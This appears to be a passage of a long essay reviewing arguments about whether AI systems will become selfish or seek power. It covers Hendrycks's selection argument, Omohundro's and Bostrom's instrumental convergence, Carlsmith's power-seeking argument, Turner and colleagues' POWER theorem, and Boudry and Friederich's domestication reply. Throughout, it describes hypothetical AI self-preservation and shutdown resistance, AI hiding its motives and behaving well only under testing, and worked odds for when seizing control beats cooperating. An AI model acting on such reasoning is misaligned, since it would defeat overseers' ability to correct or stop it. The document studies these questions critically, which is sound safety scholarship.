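Hendrycks also argues that competition has already made AI less safe. In 1997 the IBM program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million moves per second. Engineers could inspect the rules it followed, its parts had separate functions, and mathematical theory explained why its methods worked. In the 2010s, AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It could also learn other games, including Go, but it was much harder to understand why it made a particular move. Large language models then learned arithmetic and coding from text without anyone planning it. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb. Hendrycks notes that researchers who used to talk about "designing" AI now talk about "steering" it.

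This history is good evidence that developers will sacrifice transparency for performance, but much weaker evidence that selection favours selfishness. Deep learning replaced hand-written rules because it worked better, and it also happened to be harder to understand. Under the strict conditions in Hendrycks's appendix, a trait evolves by selection only if the trait itself helps its bearers to spread, and being hard to understand didn't help AlphaZero win games. An equally strong program that could explain its moves would have been at least as attractive. AlphaZero was also no more inclined than Deep Blue to protect itself or gather resources. In the ChatGPT example, the model gives bomb-making instructions to anyone who words the request cleverly, which shows that it is too compliant rather than selfish.

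Hendrycks can reply that a trait may do harm even if it accompanies success without causing it. If the best-performing systems are also the hardest to inspect, people will find it harder to notice when one of them becomes selfish. So the history supports his premise that competition can weaken safety measures, but is hardly relevant to his premise that selection produces selfishness. The history also leaves out cases in which control and commercial success went together. For example, OpenAI trained ChatGPT with human feedback to follow instructions, which made it easier to steer and more useful than the language model it was built on.

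### What counts as selfish

Besides AI that puts people out of work, Hendrycks counts as selfish an AI that pleads "please don't turn me off!" whether or not it feels anything, one that imitates a user's dead relative, and one that helps researchers build more capable models that are harder to understand. He acknowledges that many of these harms also have other causes.

This definition is broad enough to include a lot of ordinary machinery. Hendrycks compares companies that avoid AI to a clothing company that insists on hand looms. By his definition, the power loom was also selfish, because its design spread at the expense of hand weavers. The weavers suffered badly, but factory owners could always switch the looms off.

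The definition also makes one of his premises almost automatically true. A selfish system spreads its own information at others' expense, and anything that selection favours spreads its own information by definition. The AI Safety Book likewise predicts that selection on information will produce selfish behaviour, because such selection has no mechanism like the one that makes animals altruistic towards relatives. The main remaining question is whether the spreading happens at others' expense, and the answer can depend on whose interests are considered. A translation program may spread because it lets patients talk to their doctors, but it may also put interpreters out of work.

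In places, Hendrycks moves from this broad sense of "selfish" to a much stronger one. His introduction says that selfish AI agents will have no motivation to cooperate with people, although his definition a few pages later excludes motives. When he discusses catastrophe, he warns that the problem is especially serious if AI systems intend to act selfishly, because they could anticipate people's countermeasures. That is true, but examples of job losses and parasites don't show that AI systems will have such intentions. *The Selfish Machine*, a critical reply to Hendrycks, takes his conclusion in the stronger sense, as a prediction of selfish and dominant AI. In *Does Natural Selection Favor AIs over Humans*, the editor who published the reply calls the evolutionary idea influential but thinks it has serious problems.

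Much of the argument does not require AI to be hostile. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Hendrycks said that people are already designing AI systems to replace human workers as far as possible. If AI systems take over people's jobs, then their decisions, and then the development of new AI systems, people have less and less to bargain with, regardless of the systems' goals. This resembles Butler's argument that useful machines make people dependent. But people can depend on a system without losing control of it. A city depends completely on its power grid, yet engineers can still repair the grid or replace parts of it. Hendrycks needs to show that people would lose the ability to repair or replace AI systems, and the spread of labour-saving systems does not show this.

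### Fitness convergence

Hendrycks's thesis of fitness convergence would supply the missing motive. It holds that competition pushes surviving AI systems towards valuing their own spread. He imagines that some AI systems can change their own values by modifying their code, and that some of them come to value fitness directly. Systems that also value beauty, pleasure or relationships devote some resources to these, so they spread more slowly and eventually lose out. In the end, the influential systems care only about propagating themselves and displace whatever is in their way. This is the closest of Hendrycks's arguments to Bostrom's.

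Even a small disadvantage would matter in a long enough contest. Suppose an agent uses some of its resources for art and therefore multiplies 2% more slowly each round than an agent that cares only about spreading. The ratio of its numbers to its rival's would halve about every 34 rounds.

But an agent that loves art doesn't have to lose. If it understands the contest, it can copy itself as fast as its rival and put off making art until the contest is over. Selection would then favour neither agent, which weakens the claim that values must converge. This gives people little reassurance, though, because both agents would behave the same way during the contest.

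It is also unclear why an agent would adopt fitness as its goal. An agent that values beauty has good reason to keep valuing it, because rewriting itself to pursue fitness would lead to less beauty. The first fitness-maximisers would have to come from errors, or from people who built them deliberately. A few would be enough if nobody stopped them from multiplying. Human evolution also shows that selection can act for a very long time without making fitness a creature's goal. Selection gave people a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, but most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. Hendrycks could answer that people can't rewrite their own desires, whereas his AI systems can.

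Hendrycks concedes in an appendix that selfishness need not involve self-preservation or power-seeking. An agent that hoards power may spread less than one that gives some of it to offspring that will help in return. It helps if the offspring differ from one another, because a rival that found a weakness in one clone could defeat them all. A selfish agent also need not collude with other agents, because it may gain more by competing with an agent very different from itself.

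Earlier in the paper, however, Hendrycks says that an AI that does not preserve itself is by definition less likely to propagate. That may be true of a line of related agents, but it isn't true of every individual agent. An agent that shuts itself down whenever it has no work is cheaper to run, so customers might start more copies of it. If selection sometimes favours agents that accept shutdown, Hendrycks has to show why it would favour AIs that don't.

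### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes several remedies but doesn't rely on any one of them alone. He compares them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice can cover the holes in another.

Hendrycks first proposes training AI systems on better objectives. A bad objective can reward the wrong behaviour. In 1908, a dog in Paris received a steak for saving a child from the Seine and then began pushing children into the river. Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates a debate between moral theories and gives each theory delegates according to how likely people think it is to be true. Utilitarian delegates might want to replace people with happier digital minds, while Kantian delegates would refuse to allow killing. They could agree to keep people alive and make them as happy as possible.

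Objectives can't eliminate all deception, because an AI may behave well in tests and badly afterwards, just as Volkswagen's cars limited their emissions only during tests. Hendrycks therefore wants constraints inside the system as well. An "artificial conscience" would be a separate module that checks the actions an agent is considering and blocks immoral ones. Researchers could also build tools that inspect a network for signs of deception. He is more doubtful about relying on honesty, since an AI might sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was good for people.

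He also proposes a coalition of AI systems to restrain defectors. He calls it a Leviathan, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a sovereign state. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that early people banded together to stop strong individuals from dominating them. AI systems could do the same, with people's help, when one system tried to gain too much power. But the coalition would be useless against a system stronger than all the others combined, and disastrous if its members turned against people. Hendrycks wants it to remain dependent on people, but admits that evolution would work against this because AI systems could do things more efficiently without them.

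Hendrycks also calls for regulation like that of aviation, where authorities approve new aircraft before they enter service, and for international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. He would avoid giving AI systems rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's control over which systems spread.

An artificial conscience faces the same problem as Hinton's maternal AI. A company whose agents turn down profitable work will fall behind its competitors unless regulators require every company to give its agents a conscience. Hendrycks therefore needs institutions that bind all the competitors while people still control which systems run. Bostrom drew a similar conclusion in 2004, but Hendrycks hopes that many governments and companies can cooperate without a single authority over them.

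### Later versions of the argument

Hendrycks's later overview of catastrophic AI risks gives evolution a smaller role, as the broader process behind the military and corporate races to build AI. The overview also covers other dangers, such as terrorists misusing AI. His textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, returns to the subject. A summary in the online edition, the AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures*, keeps the earlier prediction that evolutionary pressures will by default lead to "selfish" AI systems, optimised for their own reproduction instead of human wellbeing.

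The AI Safety Book puts this material in its chapter on collective action problems, situations where everyone makes a sensible choice and the combined result is bad for all of them. The argument fits well there, since a company may hand important decisions to AI only because its rivals have, and all of them may regret it, even if no AI system ever develops self-interest. A rule that slowed every company equally could help in that case, whether or not Hendrycks is right about selfishness.

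## The argument that almost any goal gives reason to seek power

Instrumental convergence, on which Hinton's opening step relies, is an older argument about what a single agent has reason to do.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In a conference talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he illustrated the argument with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is unplugged, so it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It will also try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, because all of these would let it play more chess. Omohundro compared its behaviour to that of a human sociopath obsessed with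 chess.

Omohundro called a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it runs on a neural network or on hand-written rules. He expected such systems to become more consistent as they improved themselves. For example, someone with inconsistent preferences, who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, could keep buying tickets forever without ending up anywhere better. Omohundro thought a self-improving AI would look for flaws like this and remove them, until it behaved like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory.

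### Bostrom's general thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) doubts that agents have a general reason to become perfectly consistent. Removing every inconsistency takes effort, and an agent loses little by keeping some if it never meets anyone able to exploit them. But he agrees with Omohundro's main idea and generalizes it.

Bostrom begins by separating intelligence from goals. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and argues that more or less any level of it could go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Knowing that a system is brilliant therefore says little about what it wants. The instrumental convergence thesis offers another way to predict its behaviour. Some means would increase the chance of success for a wide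 range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom describes five:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists later can go on working towards its goal.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping its final goals unchanged: a future version with different goals would work for something else.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and more knowledge usually lead to better decisions.
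- Technological perfection: better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent wants.
- Resource acquisition: matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any goal.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* explains why such different goals can lead to similar behaviour. A diamond and a paperclip have almost nothing in common, but the best way to transport energy to a diamond factory is probably also a good way to transport it to a paperclip factory. The plans for the two goals resemble each other most in their early stages, when the agent is still gathering what it needs.

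The thesis has exceptions. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and one that destroys itself so that a more capable AI with the same goal can take over. Bostrom points out that software can make exact duplicates of itself, so a program may have very little reason to preserve any particular copy, and more reason to ensure that some program with its goals continues to exist.

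An agent can sometimes have more reason to change its goals than to protect them. A chess robot would normally resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) suggests that a system short of money and facing shutdown might accept payment to start promoting a company's products. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would agree to deals they would otherwise refuse.

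### How a goal leads to survival and resources

The argument that an agent will favor self-preservation doesn't specify the agent's goal. It assumes only that the agent can't achieve the goal immediately, predicts that it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, and chooses actions according to how likely they are to achieve the goal. Other things being equal, such an agent prefers actions that keep it running.

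Suppose a robot wants to solve a math problem and expects a 90% chance of success if it stays on and 20% if it doesn't. It has a strong reason to avoid shutdown, unless engineers would replace it with a better robot that has the same goal and a 95% chance of success.

Agents have a separate reason to acquire resources. An agent with more resources can do everything it could do with fewer, because it can leave the surplus unused. Apart from what it takes to get and keep them, extra resources therefore can't make its best plan worse, and they often make a better plan possible.

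The argument applies even to goals that seem easy to satisfy. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. If each check independently missed one error in a thousand, two checks would both miss one in a million, and three would all miss one in a billion. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but an agent with no better use for its resources would keep checking.

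The argument depends on the checks having almost no downside for the agent. If the agent gives even a small weight to the electricity it uses or to the annoyance of the people around it, it will stop after a few checks. Bostrom makes a similar point about agents in general. Those that can't easily gather and use resources may find that further expansion isn't worthwhile, and so may those that compete with others of similar power. He adds that nobody yet fully understands how an agent's reasons change when it thinks other superintelligences may exist.

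Neither derivation makes the agent hostile to people. Bostrom worries that it might harm them because they are made of matter it could use and might interfere with it. An agent that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might cooperate with people as long as this produced more digits, but would stop once it expected to get more by destroying them.

### Carlsmith's narrower version

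*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) limits the thesis to systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand the world well enough to answer questions such as "what would happen if people tried to turn me off?" about as accurately as people can. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans ahead but lacks the third property because it models nothing beyond the board.

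Carlsmith expects that if such a system sometimes misbehaves because it is planning towards an objective its designers didn't intend, some of that misbehaviour will by default involve seeking power they didn't intend it to have. He thinks of power as having more options, and an agent with more options is more likely to find one it prefers. An AI that pursues only what its designers want would also have reasons to gather power, but its objectives could include limits on how it does so.

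An AI can misbehave without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends electricity only to town A, not town B. This could do great harm, but engineers can fix it because the system isn't trying to stop them. The system would be much more dangerous if it also hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted removal from the grid.

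Carlsmith accepts that a grid system could plan cleverly for town A and never consider such measures. He adds that training might produce systems like this, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they see. He still considers it a "delicate dance", because the system would understand that power would help and would have to ignore this every time. He also says that this is one of the parts of his argument where its abstract concepts are most likely to mislead.

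Carlsmith cites an early example of the pattern, an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team earned anything directly for touching the blocks and ramps in the arena, but both learned to take control of them. The hiders locked away ramps they had no use for, because the seekers could use them to climb over walls. The experiment shows that training can produce resource-gathering without a reward for it. But the players learned this over many games, and it isn't clear how much they planned, so they may not have reasoned their way to it as Omohundro's robot would.

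Carlsmith's thesis is one step in a six-premise argument, and other steps concern whether people will build such systems and fail to correct them. In 2021 he estimated about a 5% chance that all six premises would hold by 2070, ending in existential catastrophe. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

### A theorem about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states, in which the agent's action in each state determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns each state a numerical reward, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

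They measure the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward an optimal policy would collect from state s onwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller γ is, the less weight later rewards get. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s already, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, and E averages over reward functions.

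A small example shows why keeping more options open is usually better. Suppose that shutdown leads to one lasting outcome, that staying on lets the agent choose among three others, and that the values of all four are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best one time in four and staying on three times in four. If the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown outcome is worth 1/2 on average, and the best of the other three is worth 3/4. These averages are also the POWER of the two positions. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be best 99 times in 100.

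The theorem doesn't require random values. Take any four different numbers, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. In six of these, shutdown gets the 10, and in the other 18 the agent does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. Suppose the long-run outcomes available after one action include a matching copy of those available after another. Then, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to states favour the action with the larger set of outcomes as favour the other.

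Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reward functions give an optimal agent a reason to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, a player killed by a ghost stays at one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

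An action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment where one move leads to a position with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a position with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first move is optimal only one time in three. The same numbers can arise when a long road reaches three towns and a short road reaches two of them. The long road gives travellers more options, but only those whose favourite is the third town should take it.

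The result also depends on how the modeller counts outcomes. An agent may care about what happens after it is switched off, such as whether people finish its work, hand it to another system or abandon it. If those count as three separate outcomes, and staying on also leads to three, then shutting down and staying on are each best for half of the possible goals. Treating shutdown as a single outcome suits a game that ends when the player dies better than it suits an agent with goals about the outside world, though such an agent can often bring about more by staying on than would happen without it.

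### Why the theorem doesn't describe trained systems

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal, even when they outperform people, and that agents in most real tasks can't see the whole state of the world. They expect their main conclusions to still hold in these cases, but they have not proved this.

Another difficulty is that developers don't pick reward functions at random. In the case with 24 arrangements, a developer who wants an AI to accept shutdown can try to choose one of the six in which shutdown has the highest value. Having 18 others doesn't make the developer likely to end up with one of them, just as having many ways to build a bridge that collapses doesn't make collapse likely. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to specify one that avoids bad power-seeking. If so, the danger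 comes from the difficulty of specifying rewards, which the theorem doesn't measure.

A trained system may also fail to pursue its reward function. In Carlsmith's example, an AI is trained to leave mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. Although its reward function correctly describes the exit, the AI may learn to look for green arrows instead, and go the wrong way when someone moves the arrow. Applying the theorem to trained systems would require knowing which goals training produces, and whether these favour shutdown as rarely as rearranged rewards do.

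### Objections from decision theory

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's later claim that instrumental convergence makes existential catastrophe the default outcome of building a superintelligence. Gallow works out which choices a rational agent would tend to make if its desires were random. The agent's biases would include a tendency to leave less to chance and a tendency to keep its present desires, as Bostrom predicted.

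The bias against chance can be small. Suppose an agent chooses among two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others, and values all four outcomes at random between 0 and 1. It would choose the coin toss a third of the time if it had no bias, but it does so about 29% of the time, because the average of two values is less likely to be very high than a single value is. Such a bias might lead an agent to prefer a reliable supplier to an unreliable one, which is much less extreme than disempowering people. To argue that the bias leads to catastrophe, one would have to show that taking control is the least risky way to get what most agents want, and this doesn't follow from random desires alone.

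Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require the bias towards keeping one's desires or goals. Once a chess robot has switched to checkers, it no longer wants to play chess, so it is not failing to pursue any goal it has. Omohundro could answer that he was predicting behaviour. While a robot still wants to play chess and ranks plans by how much chess they lead to, it will give a low rank to any plan that would turn it into a checkers player. His prediction can hold for planners of this kind even if a robot that changed its goal would not be irrational.

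In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Sharadin considers one account on which an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, and another based on how well the action fits the goal, and concludes that neither supports a dangerous form of convergence. The first account does seem too weak by itself. Seizing a power station might make a chess robot slightly more likely to win its next game, but an hour of practice would too, with much less trouble. An action can promote a goal without being the best way to pursue it, so a list of actions that would help with most goals doesn't show what an agent will do.

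### Do trained systems pursue goals coherently?

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) objects that an algorithm's goal has no meaning outside the set of possibilities its designers defined. A chess program searches through moves on a board, and unplugging the computer is not one of them. More computing power would let it search further ahead in the game, but would never lead it to prevent itself from being unplugged. This is right about chess programs and is a fair criticism of Omohundro's example. The objection is weaker against an agent that writes code and sends messages, because such an agent can affect the computer it runs on and the people in charge of it. Carlsmith's conditions include a sufficiently capable agent of this kind but exclude chess programs.

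Even a system that can affect the outside world may not plan as the argument requires. It may have learned many habits that work well in familiar situations, without any stable objective behind them. Carlsmith requires that planning explain the system's behaviour well enough to support predictions, including the prediction that it will seek power when power would help. The system doesn't have to be perfectly consistent or have an explicit list of goals. But one that plans a software project competently and forgets its purpose halfway through would fit this description poorly.

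A system could also acquire power-seeking habits without reasoning about power. According to an article on the forum LessWrong, also called *Instrumental convergence*, an agent can't plan to get more computing power until it understands that it is a program and that it does better with more resources. But if its programmers happened to give it more computing power, and it then did better, training could reinforce whatever behaviour had led to the increase. According to the article, machine learning in 2016 was not yet at the stage where such behaviour should appear. Researchers have since tested whether AI models resist shutdown, and the results bear more directly on present systems than the theory does.

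Some critics trace the desire for power to human evolutionary history, which AI systems don't share. Carlsmith replies that power is useful to a planner whatever the planner's origins, so the argument doesn't depend on AI systems resembling people. He takes more seriously the possibility that training can remove the tendency, since developers can deliberately try to make AI systems indifferent to power and no such effort shaped human evolution.

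Developers might also give systems only short-term goals. An agent that cares about nothing beyond the next hour gains little from a plan that takes a month to produce results. Carlsmith thinks this could help, but he expects people to want AI that can run factories and manage long scientific projects, and training on long tasks may produce long-term goals by default.

### Having a reason and being able to act on it

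How much power an agent seeks depends on how difficult and risky it is to get, as well as on what the agent wants. Most people would like more money, but few try to found a billion-dollar company. Carlsmith observes that most people would still cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI with a reason to control a data centre may have no way to take it, or may expect to be noticed and shut down if it tried.

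Suppose an AI can achieve 80% of what it wants by cooperating with people, and all of it by seizing control. If it tries to seize control and fails, it gets nothing. Trying makes sense only if its chance of success is above 80%. An AI that puts its chances at 30% will cooperate, however little it cares about people. Carlsmith likewise expects less capable systems to have stronger incentives to cooperate, and suggests building specialised systems. An AI that is excellent at cancer research but very bad at hacking and persuasion could be nearly as useful as a more general one, and would find it much harder to take control.

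An AI has less reason to cooperate if it expects people to correct its goals. Cooperation might then give it only 10% of what it wants, because its corrected successor would work for something else, so an attempt to seize power with an 11% chance of success would become worthwhile. Bostrom's means can reinforce each other in this way, since an agent that wants to protect its goals has more reason to gather power before anyone changes them. An AI may also stop cooperating as it becomes more capable. A system that cooperated when its chance of success was 30% may stop at 85%, even though its goals have not changed and its earlier behaviour gave its overseers no warning.

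## The case that AI systems are bred rather than wild

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador deny that an AI system would want power of its own accord. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together among our primate ancestors. Horns can help an animal win a fight without making it want to fight, and LeCun and Zador think the same is true of intelligence. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they can be highly intelligent and still have only the goals that people set for them. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* makes a similar point with jet planes, which fly better than eagles, though nobody expects them to swoop down and seize cattle.

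Omohundro and Bostrom would answer that an agent can work out for itself why survival is useful. The selection argument challenges LeCun and Zador more directly. It starts from their explanation of the survival instinct and adds that AI systems are also going through natural selection, or soon will be. If so, it follows from their own explanation that AI will acquire the instinct.

LeCun and Zador also mention female Asian elephants, which live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and orangutans, which mostly live alone. They use these animals to show that intelligence need not lead to a desire for dominance. But natural selection shaped these animals too, so it need not lead to that desire either. The outcome depends on what helps a particular animal reproduce.

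Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich apply this idea to AI in *The Selfish Machine*, published in *Philosophical Studies*. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems meet the Lewontin conditions, a minimal definition of natural selection. They object that he uses this definition to show that natural selection applies to AI, but then relies on a narrower one, in which selection is blind and nobody does the choosing, to predict that it will make AI selfish.

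### Darwinian spaces

Godfrey-Smith proposed in a 2009 book that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, which he treats as dimensions of a space. "Paradigmatic" cases, such as animals evolving in the wild, lie in one region, and "marginal" cases lie further away. Empires, for example, grow at their neighbours' expense but rarely have anything like offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves but do not mutate.

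| Dimension | What it measures | Paradigmatic case | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How closely a copy matches the original | High but imperfect: at most about one error per ten billion letters of DNA in each generation | Copies of weights are almost always exact |
| Source of variation | Where new differences come from | Mutation and sex, without foresight | Largely engineers, who can predict some effects of a change |
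| Size of steps | How much changes at once | Mostly small genetic changes | Small updates, but also complete redesigns |
| Smoothness | Whether similar designs have similar success | Mostly smooth | Mixed: further training may change a model slightly, while a new architecture may fail completely |
| Reproductive specialisation | Whether only certain parts contribute to offspring | Egg and sperm cells do, but skin cells do not | Partial: a running agent's experience reaches later models only if somebody saves it |
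| Dependence on own traits | Whether success comes from the individual's characteristics or from luck | Strong | Mixed: a model may spread because it is good or because phones come with it |
| Lines of descent | How many sources a new individual inherits from | One or two parents | Many, because companies borrow from rivals |
| Direction of selection | Whether anyone chooses which variants continue | Nobody does | Developers, customers and regulators do |

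Boudry and Friederich most emphasize the ways AI development differs sharply from life in the wild. Engineers plan many of the changes, sometimes start again from scratch, and take ideas from competitors. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection "loses traction" when improvements pass so freely between lines of descent.

A process can be far from the paradigm case of natural selection and still produce harmful results. Bacteria also pass genes between lines of descent, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. A company that copies a rival's manipulative feature within a week speeds up the spread of manipulation in much the same way. Most of the dimensions affect how quickly and reliably a population adapts but don't determine which traits it acquires.

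The argument therefore depends on the direction of selection, which Boudry and Friederich consider the most important dimension. People can use foresight both in making new variants and in choosing among them, and the choice matters more. A genetic algorithm, for example, makes random changes to candidate designs and keeps those that score best on a test. If the test rewards cheap, strong bridges, the process will tend to produce them, even though every change was random. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, similarly expects that AI systems will die out if they don't do what people want.

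### Dogs and their breeders

Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domesticated animals, meaning animals whose reproduction people control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, because most of them choose their own mates. Dog breeders have mostly bred friendly dogs and killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. This process meets the Lewontin conditions for natural selection, but it favours traits nearly opposite to selfishness. AI systems are also domesticated by this definition, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

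A domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. But a weapon that reliably attacks the targets its owner chooses is under its owner's control.

Boudry and Friederich think it is misleading to call simple AI systems "selfish" on the grounds that people keep copying them. They compare this to saying that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by giving the dog floppy ears, which make people want more spaniels. They argue that the breeders' taste for floppy ears already explains why the ears spread.

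Thousands of years of breeding have not removed every unwanted instinct from domestic animals. In his summary of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry notes that dogs still sometimes bite, and that cattle and pigs struggle when people try to slaughter them. But he thinks AI could be more submissive than any animal, with no drive for self-preservation at all.

But language models do have something like a wild ancestor in the human writing they are trained on. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry attributes the deceptive text that models produce to their training on writing by people, "with all our foibles and inner demons". That writing also contains many descriptions of people protecting themselves and seeking power. Developers may therefore have to train such behaviour out of a model, much as dog breeders had to deal with the instincts of wolves.

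### Natural selection at one remove

Many philosophers of biology consider breeding a form of natural selection. Robert Brandon, quoted in *The causes of COVID-19*, says that artificial selection is one type of natural selection. In *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"*, Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026) argue that Darwin's comparison between breeders and nature was a generalisation from a large body of evidence, not just a teaching aid. Darwin also described "unconscious selection", in which people keep their best animals without intending to change the breed. It lies between deliberate breeding and selection in the wild.

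Boudry and Friederich regard the classification as a question of words. They say Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between artificial and natural selection in an appendix because it has little theoretical importance in biology, but they argue that it matters a great deal for predicting how AI systems will behave. As Darwin put it, "Man selects only for his own good", whereas nature selects for the good of the creature itself.

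Hendrycks's main text suggests a better reply, based on his argument that competition limits what developers can choose. If competition forces cautious developers to change their methods or close, it selects among the developers who breed AI systems, and through them among the systems. On this view, artificial selection under competition is an indirect form of natural selection.

Dairy farming suggests that Hendrycks is right about the pressure on breeders but not necessarily about its result. Farmers with low-yielding cows struggled to compete with farmers who bred for milk, so they had little choice about which cows to keep. High-yielding cows are more prone to udder infections, which no farmer wanted. But the trait that competition rewarded was useful to farmers, and the cows did not become more inclined to resist them.

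Hendrycks must therefore also assume that the systems that keep a developer competitive are selfish towards the developer or its customers. Boudry doubts this even for rival states. A government might want robots that kill whomever it chooses, but not robots that turn on the government itself.

Hendrycks could still be right, since breeding for one trait can also bring an unwanted one, as with the udder infections. Companies want agents that can work for weeks despite interruptions, and that persistence might make them harder to stop. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that there is a trade-off between how useful evolving AI is and how easily people can control it. If they are right, developers who want only more useful systems could end up breeding less controllable ones.

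### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition can make a dangerous technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, but passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although critics had predicted that competition between operators would erode safety standards.

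The history of nuclear power doesn't show that competition alone made the technology safer. Boudry attributes much of the improvement to public fear of radiation, and complains that strict rules have made reactors expensive and slow to build. Nuclear power became safer partly because governments accepted rules that made it less competitive. They may be less willing to accept such rules for AI if they think a rival country will pull ahead.

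Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences between AI and older technologies. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, but a general AI system could cause harm in so many ways that regulators might not think of them all. Developers also understand the inner workings of a neural network much less well than engineers understand those of an aeroplane. But Boudry and Friederich argue that neither difference gives selfish systems an advantage, because a system with many uses will face many kinds of tests, and people can select for good behaviour without knowing what produces it.

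Airlines also show the limits of this reply. A crash is hard to hide, so passengers and regulators can punish an unsafe airline. A selfish AI system that behaves well whenever people are checking might escape punishment for much longer.

### Breeding something cleverer than the breeder

The abstract of *Evolvable AI*, reprinted by The Living Library, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry equates this with his own distinction between domesticated and feral systems. But Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think his comparison with livestock is falsely reassuring. According to Boudry, they object that farmers selected traits such as fur colour and the taste of milk, which did not affect farmers' control over their animals, whereas AI developers select for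 intelligence, and people control animals largely because people are more intelligent. NeuroLogica Blog (2026) adds that nobody has yet bred an animal to be more intelligent than humans.

Boudry answers that programmers have spent decades selecting chess computers for greater ability. The programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. However, a chess program evaluates only chess moves, so its skill gives it no way to deceive a programmer. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) says that breeding made dogs tamer and in some ways smarter at the same time, but dogs are also a weak precedent because they can find bombs and guide blind people without outwitting their trainers. Past breeding therefore offers no example of people controlling, or losing control of, something that understood the breeding programme better than they did.

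Boudry and Friederich consider an AI with "situational awareness", one that understands what it is and how people train and select it. They agree that if such an AI were selfish, it would try to hide its motives. But they argue that this reasoning threatens to become circular, because the AI has no reason to hide unless it is already selfish. For selection to produce this selfishness, the trait would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and removing it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

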